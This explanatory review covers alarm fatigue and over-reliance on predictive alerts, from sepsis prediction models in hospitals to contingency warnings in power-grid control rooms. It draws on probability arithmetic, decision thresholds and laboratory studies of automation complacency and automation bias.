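# Over-reliance and alarm fatigue with predictive AI alerts in hospitals and power-grid control rooms

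## What a predictive alert is and how hospitals and grid control rooms use one

A predictive alert is a message that an event is likely soon. A computer model estimates the risk from recent data, and when the estimate crosses a preset threshold, software sends the message to someone who can respond. Hospitals use these alerts for sepsis, cardiac arrest and low blood pressure. Control rooms for high-voltage power grids use forecasts in a similar way, to find lines that may carry too much current later in the day or the next day.

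An alarm, unlike a predictive alert, signals that a measured value, such as a patient's pulse or the current in a cable, is already outside its limits. Nurses and grid operators get both, often in the same shift, and "warning" here covers both.

Alarm fatigue and over-reliance are opposite errors in responding to warnings. People with alarm fatigue have seen so many warnings come to nothing that they respond late or not at all. People who over-rely on a system trust it more than its accuracy justifies, so they stop checking for themselves and miss what it misses.

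### One sepsis alert, from record to nurse

Sepsis is a disordered response to infection that can damage the patient's own organs. Fluids and antibiotics help more the earlier they start, but sepsis looks so different between patients that staff can easily miss it. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model called COMPOSER warns of sepsis in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego.

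*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that scores a patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. Every hour, software collects the patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines from the electronic health record, and the network uses them to calculate the score. Some patients look unlike anyone in the training data, perhaps because someone typed a wrong value or the case is unusual. To reduce false alarms, the model is designed to mark these cases "indeterminate" instead of producing a doubtful score.

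Lowering the alert threshold catches more sepsis but also interrupts nurses unnecessarily more often. The San Diego team set the threshold for a sensitivity of 80%. Sensitivity is the share of real events that trigger a warning, so the model should flag 80 of every 100 patients who go on to develop sepsis. The other 20 are misses, events for which the system gave no warning. Earlier work had found that the same setting gave a positive predictive value (PPV), the share of warnings that turn out to be right, of 20.1%. If we treat both figures as counts of patients, the 80 correct alerts come with roughly 320 false alarms, which are warnings of an event that is not happening and would not have happened.

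A model can give four wrong alerts for every right one without being a bad model. It may have high specificity, meaning that few non-events trigger a warning, and still produce mostly false alarms if the base rate (how common the event is among the people monitored) is low.

When a score is above the threshold, the software writes it into the patient's record, and a message appears only when a nurse next has that patient's chart open. The message warns of severe sepsis and lists the main factors behind the score. The nurse can reply that there is no suspicion of infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that they will notify the doctor immediately. With the last reply, the nurse can also start a chat with the doctor from the same window. The alert then stays off for that patient for 8 hours if the nurse reported no suspicion of infection, or 12 hours after either of the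 other replies.

Boussina and colleagues chose nurses to receive the alerts because nurses open charts all the time. An emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once and won't see an alert in one patient's chart while working elsewhere. The nurse therefore decides, while caring for other patients, whether the alert is worth a doctor's attention. Nurses passed about 55% of the alerts on to a doctor and closed about 6% without replying.

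The nurses received 235 alerts a month in total, or 1.65 each. The two departments saw around 240 patients with sepsis a month, so the threshold alone, with a sensitivity of 80% and a PPV of 20%, would have produced more than 900 alerts. The delivery rules probably account for most of the difference. No message appears if the patient has already started the standard package of sepsis care or has left the department, or if nobody opens the chart. A hospital can therefore change how many false alarms its nurses see by adjusting these rules, without changing the model.

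An alert that calls for no response is a non-actionable alarm, even if it is correct. A sepsis alert for a patient already on antibiotics for sepsis is one example. Other alerts are hard to classify as true or false. If a nurse calls the doctor, the doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient never develops sepsis, either the alert was false or the treatment worked, and no one can tell which from that patient's record alone. This problem arises when people act on a prediction, but not when an alarm reports a current measurement such as pulse rate.

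Most American hospitals run predictive models inside their electronic records. The most common use is to estimate how an inpatient's condition will develop. At Duke University Hospital, the Sepsis Watch system updates its risk scores every hour and checks every five minutes for patients who meet the criteria for sepsis. During a six-month pilot, an average of 14 patients a day met those criteria and 7 were at high risk, according to the review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

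### One grid warning, from forecast to operator

Grid operators have to keep the current in each line below the level at which the line overheats. The usual standard, the N-1 rule, also requires the grid to stay within its limits if any single element, such as a line or a transformer, fails. Operators therefore spend much of their time worrying about overloads that have not happened but would if one element failed.

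*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how staff at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, use the next day's power forecasts each evening to check whether currents and voltages will stay within limits. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, by Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), sets out the calculation for line loading. For each hour of the next day, software removes one element at a time from a model of the grid, calculates how the power would flow without it, and divides the flow in each remaining line by that line's limit. If the highest result is above 100%, it is a predicted overload. For example, the software might predict that if line A fails at 8 a.m., line B will carry 112% of its limit.

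The operator now needs a remedy. One is to change the layout of the network by opening or closing busbar couplers, the switches that join or separate the main conductors inside a substation. This sends power by other routes over existing lines. Another is redispatch, which means changing how much each generator produces, and it costs a good deal more. Switching wears the equipment and carries a small risk of error, so Groeneveld and colleagues score each plan on four measures: the worst line loading, the largest number of extra splits in the network, the number of changes during the day, and the hours spent away from the normal layout. A plan that does well on one measure often does badly on another, so TenneT's GridOptions tool presents a table of options and the operator chooses among them.

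At other companies, staff draw up the list from experience. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes two transmission operators whose staff still find switching plans this way, and reports that they must settle on a plan before the main stages of redispatch planning, which leaves very little time.

During the day, control rooms repeat the exercise on current data, which is called real-time contingency analysis. North American reliability standards require an assessment every 30 minutes, according to a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy* (Li and Hedman, 2019) reports more frequent runs in practice, every six minutes in New England and every five in California. Each California run simulates about 2,200 failures and alerts the operator to those that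 could cause overloads or voltage problems.

How long the operator then has to act depends on the line and the size of the overload. On the large grid that PJM runs in the eastern United States, a line can typically carry its emergency rating for between 15 minutes and four hours, and its higher "load dump" rating for 15 minutes at most, according to *Understanding PJM Ratings*, an explainer by the consultancy Simple Thread. The person who sees the warning may also need someone else to act. Under a manual revision from PJM (2018), PJM's staff send a formal warning to the dispatcher at the company that owns the equipment, stating that enough load must be shed, by cutting customers off, to keep the flow below the emergency rating or another agreed level.

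Sometimes operators would have no time to respond after a failure. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM's studies predicted several overloads around Baltimore, with about 1,200 megawatts of demand at risk. The outages could have spread faster than operators could deal with them. PJM acted on the prediction by starting emergency procedures in the Baltimore zone and calling for extra generators to start.

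Unlike a sepsis alert, a contingency warning is conditional. It means that a line will overload if a particular element fails. On most days that element does not fail, so a warning can be correct without an overload occurring. This makes hospital vocabulary awkward to apply. A contingency warning is false if the forecast or network data behind it were wrong and the line would have carried the load. Counting overloads does not show whether a warning was false. To the operator, a month of correct warnings with no consequences may feel much like a month of false ones. Evidence from hospitals cannot show whether operators respond to the two in the same way.

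### What predictive AI does in control rooms now

Contingency analysis relies mostly on physics, using software that solves equations for the flow of power and does not learn from past cases. Machine learning comes in mainly through forecasts of electricity demand and of wind and solar supply. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* lists predicting supply and demand among grid operators' current uses of AI, along with monitoring transmission lines and isolating faults.

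*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a document from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes two forecasting tools in use, one for the charge left in the grid's batteries and one for the demand of large flexible customers. Both forecast from two hours to a week ahead and update hourly. A third tool, for detecting anomalies in market prices, was still in development. The existing price check relies on fixed rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. The document lists other applications only as potential uses, including tracing dangerous oscillations, forecasting breakdowns, speeding up security studies and recommending actions in an emergency.

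*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) found that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven results and outputs nobody can audit limit wider use. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes US Energy Department funding for tools that would support operators in real time.

Tools that propose switching plans are somewhat further along. NESO, the British system operator, counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States that were using partly developed versions. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the control-room operators. At present, predictive AI on the grid typically supplies a forecast or a suggestion, and a person decides what to do.

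### Two failures, sometimes in one person

Alarm fatigue is a decline in response to warnings after exposure to many of them. When the warnings are messages on a screen, people usually call it alert fatigue. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition; many offered only loose descriptions. Their working definition adds sensory overload and emotional strain to the loss of response, and researchers disagree about how to measure any of these. They describe how false alarms reduce trust until staff disregard a real warning.

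To override an alert is to dismiss it without doing what it recommends. An override alone is not evidence of fatigue, because a nurse may have examined the patient and correctly judged a sepsis alert to be false. The concern is that nurses will stop examining the patient before they override an alert.

Over-reliance takes more than one form. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave none, despite evidence to the contrary. Supervising a good warning system is difficult partly because it requires vigilance, which is sustained attention to a task in which the events to be noticed are rare. People who do a task with a machine's help for long enough may also lose the ability to do it alone, which is called deskilling. CIGRE, the international association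 of grid engineers, has raised a related concern that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

A person can be too sceptical of a system's alerts and too trusting of its silence at the same time. Responding when the system warns is called compliance, and treating its silence as a sign that all is well is called reliance. A nurse using a sepsis model whose alerts are wrong four times in five may come to dismiss them almost unread, yet never look twice at a patient who has not triggered one. Both habits make sense given what the nurse has seen, since most alerts were wrong and silence was nearly always right, because most patients do not have sepsis. Missed cases are also harder to learn from than false alarms, because a false alarm appears on the nurse's own screen, while a miss may come to light days later on another ward.

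The absence of an alert can also have several causes that look the same on the screen. In a hospital, the model may have classified the case as low risk or indeterminate, or a colleague may have answered "no infection suspected" earlier in the shift, which switches the alert off for 8 hours, twice the model's prediction window. In a control room, the software simulates only the failures on its list. Groeneveld and colleagues point out that a line loading below 100% in the Dutch calculation rules out overheating in the cases tested but does not show that voltages are safe or that the grid will remain stable. An operator who is tired of the same overload warning every afternoon can still read too much into a clear screen.

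## What probability and theories of attention predict

A high override rate can reflect fatigue or good judgement. A probability calculation can estimate what share of a system's alerts staff should dismiss, and research on attention suggests where they are likely to dismiss more than that.

### Why a good model sends mostly false alarms

If 20 of 1,000 hospital patients will deteriorate on a given day, a model with a sensitivity of 80% flags 16 of them and misses 4. If its specificity is 90%, it also flags 10% of the 980 patients who will not deteriorate, which makes 98 false alarms. Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 16 are correct, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 16/114, or 14%.

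The same steps work for any base rate *p*:

PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients who get a correct alert divided by the share who get any alert. If only 2 patients in 1,000 will deteriorate, the same model has a PPV of about 1.6%.

| Deteriorating, per 1,000 | Correct alerts | False alarms | PPV | Misses | Patients with no alert |
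|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 | 886 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 99.8 | 1.6% | 0.4 | 898.6 |

The number of false alarms hardly differs between the two wards, because nearly every patient on both is stable. The model also performs equally well on both, since an alert multiplies the odds of deterioration by eight (80% divided by 10%). But where deterioration is very rare, the odds are still low after an alert.

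The figure of 20 in 1,000 is realistic. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) puts the rate of deterioration on general wards at about 0.02 per patient per day. At that rate, a third of alerts are false even if the model has 99% sensitivity and specificity. If specificity falls to 96%, two thirds are false. The paper also describes an 18-year-old blood donor who repeatedly tested positive for HIV. The test caught nearly every infection and had a specificity of 99.5%, but so few women like her had HIV that her chance of infection was about 4%.

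The C-statistic, the usual measure of such models, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who will deteriorate than to one who won't. It doesn't account for the base rate. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two made-up scores. The first has a C-statistic of 0.93 and, at a workable threshold, catches 85% of deteriorations and produces 16 alerts a day per 100 patients, of which 11% are right. The second has a C-statistic of 0.88, catches 70% of deteriorations, and produces six alerts a day, of which 30% are right. A hospital that chose by C-statistic alone would get the score with more false alarms. Romero-Brufau and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity together with either PPV or the number of patients staff must examine to find one real case, which is 1 divided by PPV. In the table, that number is about 7 on the first ward and 63 on the second.

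### When responding pays

Whether a PPV of 14% is bad depends on what a response costs and what it can achieve. Let C be the cost of a needless response and B the net benefit of a needed one, after subtracting the cost of responding. On average, answering an alert gains PPV × B and loses (1 − PPV) × C. The gain is larger when

PPV > C / (B + C)

Doctors have long used the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's version as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease. Replacing H with C makes the two expressions identical.

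Suppose the benefit of a needed response (B) is 20 times the harm of a needless one (C). Responding is then worthwhile on average if the PPV is above 1/21, or 4.8%. On a ward where 20 in 1,000 patients deteriorate, the PPV is 14%, and answering all 114 alerts brings a net benefit of 222C. Where only 2 in 1,000 deteriorate, the PPV is 1.6%, and answering every alert brings a net loss of 68C, so a nurse who ignored them all would do better than one who answered them all. Responding there would be worthwhile only if B were more than 62 times C, compared with about 6 times on the first ward.

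Ignoring many alerts can therefore be rational. But the rule needs honest values for B and C, and both are easy to get wrong.

B should include only the harm that a response can prevent, but people tend to set it too high by thinking of the life at stake. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how to account for this when the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, as with most predictive alerts. Treatment is worthwhile in these cases when the risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the proportion of events it prevents. If early treatment causes harm equivalent to 2% of an event and prevents half of all events, the threshold is 4%. If it prevents only a tenth, the threshold rises to 20%. B is also close to zero when the nurse already knew about the problem, as with a sepsis alert for a patient already on antibiotics.

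C depends on how busy the ward is. Spending five minutes at a bedside disrupts little on a quiet night but a good deal when three other patients are waiting. The nurse also bears most of this burden, while the benefit goes to the patient. A hospital and its staff could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about which alerts are worth answering.

Clinicians can respond to an alert by checking the patient before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) work out one threshold for testing and a higher one for treating without testing. A quick look at the patient serves as the test. Because it takes little time, it can be worth doing at a PPV too low to justify giving a drug. Romero-Brufau and colleagues defend low PPVs on this ground, provided that the check is brief.

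On the grid, the calculation must also include the probability of the failure itself, because a contingency warning describes what will happen if a particular element fails. In an invented example, such a warning is correct 90% of the time, and the line in question has a one in 1,000 chance of failing that afternoon. A preventive switching action then has a 0.0009 probability of averting an overload, so it is worthwhile only if the overload would do more than about 1,100 times as much harm as the switching. An operator who judged each warning this way might therefore take no action on most of them. The N-1 rule removes that discretion because it applies however unlikely the failure is.

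Choosing a threshold becomes harder if users respond less as false alarms increase. Roulston and Smith examined this problem for weather warnings in *The boy who cried wolf*. When protection costs much less than the damage, the usual calculation sets a low threshold for warning people. Roulston and Smith instead assumed that the share of people who act equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn, so that warnings issued from 30% upwards move 30% of the public. The best threshold then rises to about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's severe weather service was using for early warnings. They did not measure this link between threshold and response, and their calculation treats all levels of risk as equally common, which they are not on a hospital ward. Still, people may act on fewer events when the threshold is lowered, even though the alerts cover more of them.

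### Trusting the alert and trusting the silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer separated compliance with alerts from reliance on silence because a rational person has different grounds for each. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler summarise the argument in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*. Compliance should follow the positive predictive value (PPV), the chance that something is wrong when the system warns. Reliance should follow the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent cases in which nothing is wrong. False alarms should therefore not make people doubt the silence, and misses should not make them doubt the alerts.

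In the example with 20 deteriorating patients, 882 of the 886 patients who trigger no alert are fine, so NPV is 99.5%, compared with a PPV of 14%. NPV is this high mostly because few patients deteriorate. Without the software, a nurse who assumed that every patient would be fine would be right 98% of the time. The absence of an alert lowers a patient's estimated risk from 2% to about 0.45%.

Under the response rule, with B at 20 times C, a risk of 0.45% doesn't justify an extra check, so the nurse can reasonably make fewer extra visits to patients who haven't triggered an alert. Yet one in five of the patients who deteriorate is in that group. Over-reliance begins when the nurse treats the absence of an alert as stronger evidence than the drop in risk justifies, for example by dismissing a patient's grey skin and fast breathing because the screen is clear.

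A nurse usually has evidence of this kind. In *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, Meyer and Kuchar (2020) calculated how to combine it with an alert. They treat the person and the system as two imperfect detectors. Each has a sensitivity score, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which is the number of standard deviations separating its readings for events from its readings for non-events. A detector with a d′ of 0 does no better than chance. The person should act on weaker evidence than usual after an alert and require stronger evidence than usual when the system is silent. How much the person should adjust depends only on the quality of the system.

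Combining a person with an alert system brings only a modest gain. If both have a d′ of 1, together they can reach at most about 1.3. If the system has 2 and the person 1, the pair reaches 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. Meyer and Kuchar also show that a skilled person who trusts a poor system too much performs worse than they would without it. When a person doubts a very good system, the pair does worse than the system alone. Their calculation assumes that the person and the system make unrelated errors. A nurse who reads the same chart as the software probably adds less than these figures suggest, and one who has just talked to the patient may add more.

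Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, measure a person's contribution by how much uncertainty about their choice remains once the system's output is known. If the output fully determines the choice, the person contributes nothing. They calculate that a person with a detection sensitivity (d′) of 1 who makes the best possible use of a system with a d′ of 2.3 would contribute 12%. With the abilities reversed, the figure is 87%. Someone making ideal use of a much better system will therefore usually follow its recommendations. An observer who sees an operator accept nearly all of them can't tell good judgement from automation bias without knowing how accurate the operator and the system each are alone.

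People who have no evidence of their own should answer every alert if PPV is above the threshold and none if it is below. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, contrast this with probability matching, in which people answer alerts about as often as the alerts are right. Matching produces worse results, though it feels like a fair compromise. In the example with a PPV of 14%, a nurse who answered a random 14% of alerts would collect about 31 units of benefit, compared with 222 from answering all of them.

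### Where attention goes

These calculations assume that people can direct their attention at will. Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately until Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that attention plays a central part in each.

In their account, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A nurse with six patients must look away from something, and the obvious choice is whatever a machine is already monitoring. This usually does no harm because the machine is usually right, so the nurse gets a little more done and has no reason to look sooner next time. The habit can grow without anyone deciding to trust the machine more, and only a failure that the nurse notices will interrupt it.

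Researchers divide automation bias into omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice. A clinician might commit the second kind by giving fluids after a sepsis alert to a patient whose breathlessness comes from heart failure. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that such errors depend on attention as well as on a general tendency to take shortcuts in decisions. Evidence that the system is wrong may be visible, but the person doesn't look for it, or looks at it without taking it in.

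They found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If that holds in hospitals and control rooms, telling staff to stay alert will achieve very little.

The word "complacency", however, implies that someone checked less often than they should have, so using it requires a standard for how often they should have checked. The arithmetic above shows that the right amount of checking falls as a system improves. If a nurse misses a rare failure after months in which the system correctly gave no alerts, the miss alone doesn't show whether the nurse was careless or divided limited time sensibly and was unlucky.

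### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is about industrial process control, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Its opening paragraph cites electric power networks as highly automated systems that still need human supervision. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining work is usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

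Bainbridge cites vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add an alarm system, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system stops working. Making operators write down readings at intervals doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable.

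Taking over from an automated system is hard partly because skill fades without use. An experienced operator changes a process with a few smooth adjustments, but after a long spell of monitoring, the same person may overshoot and correct repeatedly, as a novice does. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those running processes by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, but an operator who must suddenly take over from a failing machine doesn't have that time. Failures also tend to require unusual actions, so operators whose skills have faded need to be more skilled than normal. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest spending on training.

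Much of this is reasoning from small studies and industry experience, including one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. A later paper, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, examined case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. It looked for places where the ironies persisted, so it is weak evidence of how common they are.

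Bainbridge's argument fits some predictive alerts better than others. A sepsis alert doesn't treat the patient, so nurses still regularly practice examining patients and giving drugs. The skill most at risk is noticing a sick patient without a prompt. Grid control is closer to what Bainbridge had in mind, because an operator who only ever chooses from a list of computed switching plans gets little practice at devising one.

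### Why better accuracy can push the two failures in opposite directions

Suppose the hospital replaces its model with one that has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among the same 1,000 patients, it flags 19 of the 20 who will deteriorate and gives about 10 false alarms. Alerts fall from 114 to 29, and PPV rises from 14% to 66%. Every theory here predicts that staff will respond to more of the alerts they receive.

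The same improvement removes most of the reasons to keep checking. The absence of an alert is now wrong once in about 970 cases instead of once in about 220, so the nurse gets fewer reminders that the system can fail. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms gain a lot of experience thinking about the process, and a quiet system gives the nurse less of that practice. When the system does miss a patient, the nurse may be less likely to notice than before.

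The ward could still be safer with the new model. If nurses used to catch half of the old model's four misses, two patients went undetected. The new model misses only one, so at most one patient can go undetected, even if nurses catch none. Complacency would cancel the improvement in missed cases only if nurses had been catching at least three of the four. Complacency is more dangerous where people are good at finding what the model misses, or where a single miss can be catastrophic, as on a power grid.

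Raising the alert threshold on the old model reduces false alarms and increases PPV, but it also increases misses. A rational nurse would then trust alerts more and the absence of an alert slightly less. It is at least as plausible that seeing fewer alerts makes staff trust both more, in which case the hospital has reduced fatigue but made staff more confident in a system that now misses more.

### Which predictions can be tested

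The claims about compliance and reliance are the easiest to test. An experimenter can hold PPV constant while changing NPV, or the reverse, and measure how people respond. Wiczorek and colleagues did this and found that reliance also depended on PPV, contrary to the rational prediction. Experimenters can also fix the rewards and penalties, which lets them distinguish people who follow the response rule from people who match probabilities.

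On a real ward, it is much harder to judge whether a response rate is rational, because nobody writes down B and C, and some pair of values will justify almost any rate. Even PPV is uncertain once staff act on alerts and prevent some of the predicted events. It is more useful to check whether staff dismiss false alarms more often than correct alerts. If they dismiss both equally often, they are adding no judgement of their own, even if the overall rate is sensible.

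If repeated exposure to alerts causes alarm fatigue, people who have already received hundreds of alerts should respond less than newcomers who face the same PPV and workload. The response rule doesn't predict this difference. Under that rule, people ignore alerts only because PPV is low, so their response should depend on PPV and current workload, and it should recover once they learn that the alerts have improved. To distinguish these explanations, a study must vary past exposure while holding PPV and workload constant. A hospital can't do this by counting alerts and responses, because busy days bring both more alerts and more work.

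Researchers can test for complacency where they can make a system fail on purpose, which is possible in a simulator but not with sick patients. Natural misses are rare, and the improved model in the example produces only one per 1,000 patient-days. Experimenters get around this by making events common, which makes the experiments less realistic. Events made up 40% of the trials in Douer and Meyer's first experiment, where a system with 87% sensitivity and 87% specificity had a PPV of 82%. On a ward where 2% of patients deteriorate, the same system would have a PPV of 12%, so a nurse would have much less reason to trust its alerts than the participants did.

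Testing Bainbridge's claim about lost skill requires a different design. Researchers would measure how well people do a task alone, let them work with the machine for some time, then take it away and measure again. To attribute any decline to the machine, they would also need a comparison group that kept working without it.

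## Laboratory experiments on false alarms, missed events and complacency

In many laboratory experiments on imperfect warnings, one person does two or three tasks at once in a simplified flight simulator while an automated aid monitors one of the tasks. A comparison group often does the same tasks without the aid.

### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines late in a watch. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth described a test he built to study this. A pointer moved around a plain clock face one step every second, and about 12 times in each half hour it jumped two steps. Participants watched for two hours and pressed a key when they saw a double jump. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the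 second, and got only slightly worse after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

People also miss rare targets in tasks that don't require long periods of watching. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe's group traced most of this effect to a change in criterion, the amount of evidence a person needs before reporting a target.

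People are partly right to ask for more evidence when targets are rare, for the same reason that an alert means less on a ward where few patients deteriorate. But doing so makes them bad at catching what a machine misses. In the earlier example of a ward with 1,000 patients, the model missed four, so its misses were rarer than Wolfe's rarest tools.

### Complacency in the flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran two experiments with 40 people for *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first, with 24 adults. Participants kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge drifted off centre. The software usually detected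 and corrected the drift. If it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press a key.

For half the participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, 14 of 16 for some people and 9 of 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. People with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with the constant software caught far fewer, and the gap was already clear in the second block. When the experimenters shut the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up. In the 1993 paper, people who had only the gauges to watch detected faults very efficiently regardless of how reliable the software was.

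That last result supports the view that complacency comes from competition for attention. More surprisingly, the constant group did no better with software that missed seven faults per block than with software that missed two, although a sensible supervisor would check the worse software far more often. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an early judgement of a machine and stop revising it if the machine's behaviour never changes. They had also told both groups to focus on the other two tasks, which explains some of the neglect of the gauges but not why one group did so much better than the other.

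Other experiments found that people monitor less as the aid improves. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, gave 52 engineering students an alarm for the gauges in a newer version of the same simulator, and 13 others no alarm. Students whose alarm missed 5 of 16 faults caught 75% of the missed faults themselves, while students whose alarm missed only one caught 51%. With 13 people in each group, this trend was not statistically significant. It also did little harm, because the better alarm left fewer faults for students to catch. On average, about 0.5 faults went undetected in ten minutes with the better alarm, compared with 1.25 with the worse one.

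### Following the machine and waiting for it

Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and Kathleen Mosier of NASA studied what they named automation bias. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulator through 100 events, such as a gauge entering a red zone or the aircraft passing a point on the map. Half had an aid that announced each event and told them which button to press. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always correct.

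The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Only one student followed none of the six, while 23% followed them all.

These students trusted the aid less than it deserved, so excessive trust is an unlikely explanation for their errors. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They knew it was fallible and had the correct reading on the same screen, but they were not in the habit of checking it. Telling people that a system makes mistakes may therefore do little by itself.

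The aid still improved accuracy overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer right on the 12 where the aid failed. If each error the aid caused did more than about 1.8 times the damage of an error it prevented, the students would have been better off without it.

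Reliable systems usually fail after a run of perfect performance, so experiments that reproduce this pattern are especially informative. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) had participants diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with an aid that was right several times in a row. Then, without warning, the aid gave either no advice or wrong advice. Participants who got no advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, while accuracy fell much more among those who got wrong advice.

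This suggests that when grid operators choose from a computed list of switching plans, a list containing a bad plan is more dangerous than an empty one. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in the experiment was running a grid.

People also differ a good deal in how they treat automation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review by Gawron (2019), reports that students who scored high on a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation were worse at spotting its failures, and that their scores correlated strongly with a tendency to boredom. The review also describes experiments by Riley in which people could choose whether to use an automated aid. Only 35% of the students used it under normal conditions and 50% when they were busy, but a third of the pilots kept it on throughout a period when it was failing.

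### What false alarms do to attention

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, at the University of Illinois, compared warning systems that give false alarms with ones that miss failures. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone while a camera recorded where they looked. They navigated, searched the ground for targets and watched gauges for ten system failures. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one that sounded at every failure, and the others had one that was right in 60% of cases. For some pilots in this last group, the aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure. For the rest, it gave one false alarm and missed three failures.

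| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of viewing time on the gauges when not busy | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

Pilots whose aid mostly gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, almost as long as pilots who had no alert. Once they looked, they took about seven seconds longer to respond than pilots with a perfect aid. Pilots whose aid mostly missed failures looked as soon as it sounded, but they spent more time watching the gauges between alerts. When pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure, so false alarms did harm only when something else needed the pilots' attention.

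There were very few failures, and some of the differences in viewing time were only marginally significant. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley therefore ran a more demanding test with 32 students, reported in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). On each of 80 half-minute trials, a student tracked a target with a joystick and did mental arithmetic to work out whether a gauge had left its safe range, which happened on half the trials. One group's aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, while another's gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

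False alarms slowed people's responses but didn't stop them from responding. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms still reported 93% of the failures it announced, but took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for students whose aid missed failures but never gave false alarms. The false-alarm group also accepted 35% of the false alarms. Even on the arithmetic task alone, they did worse than students with no aid.

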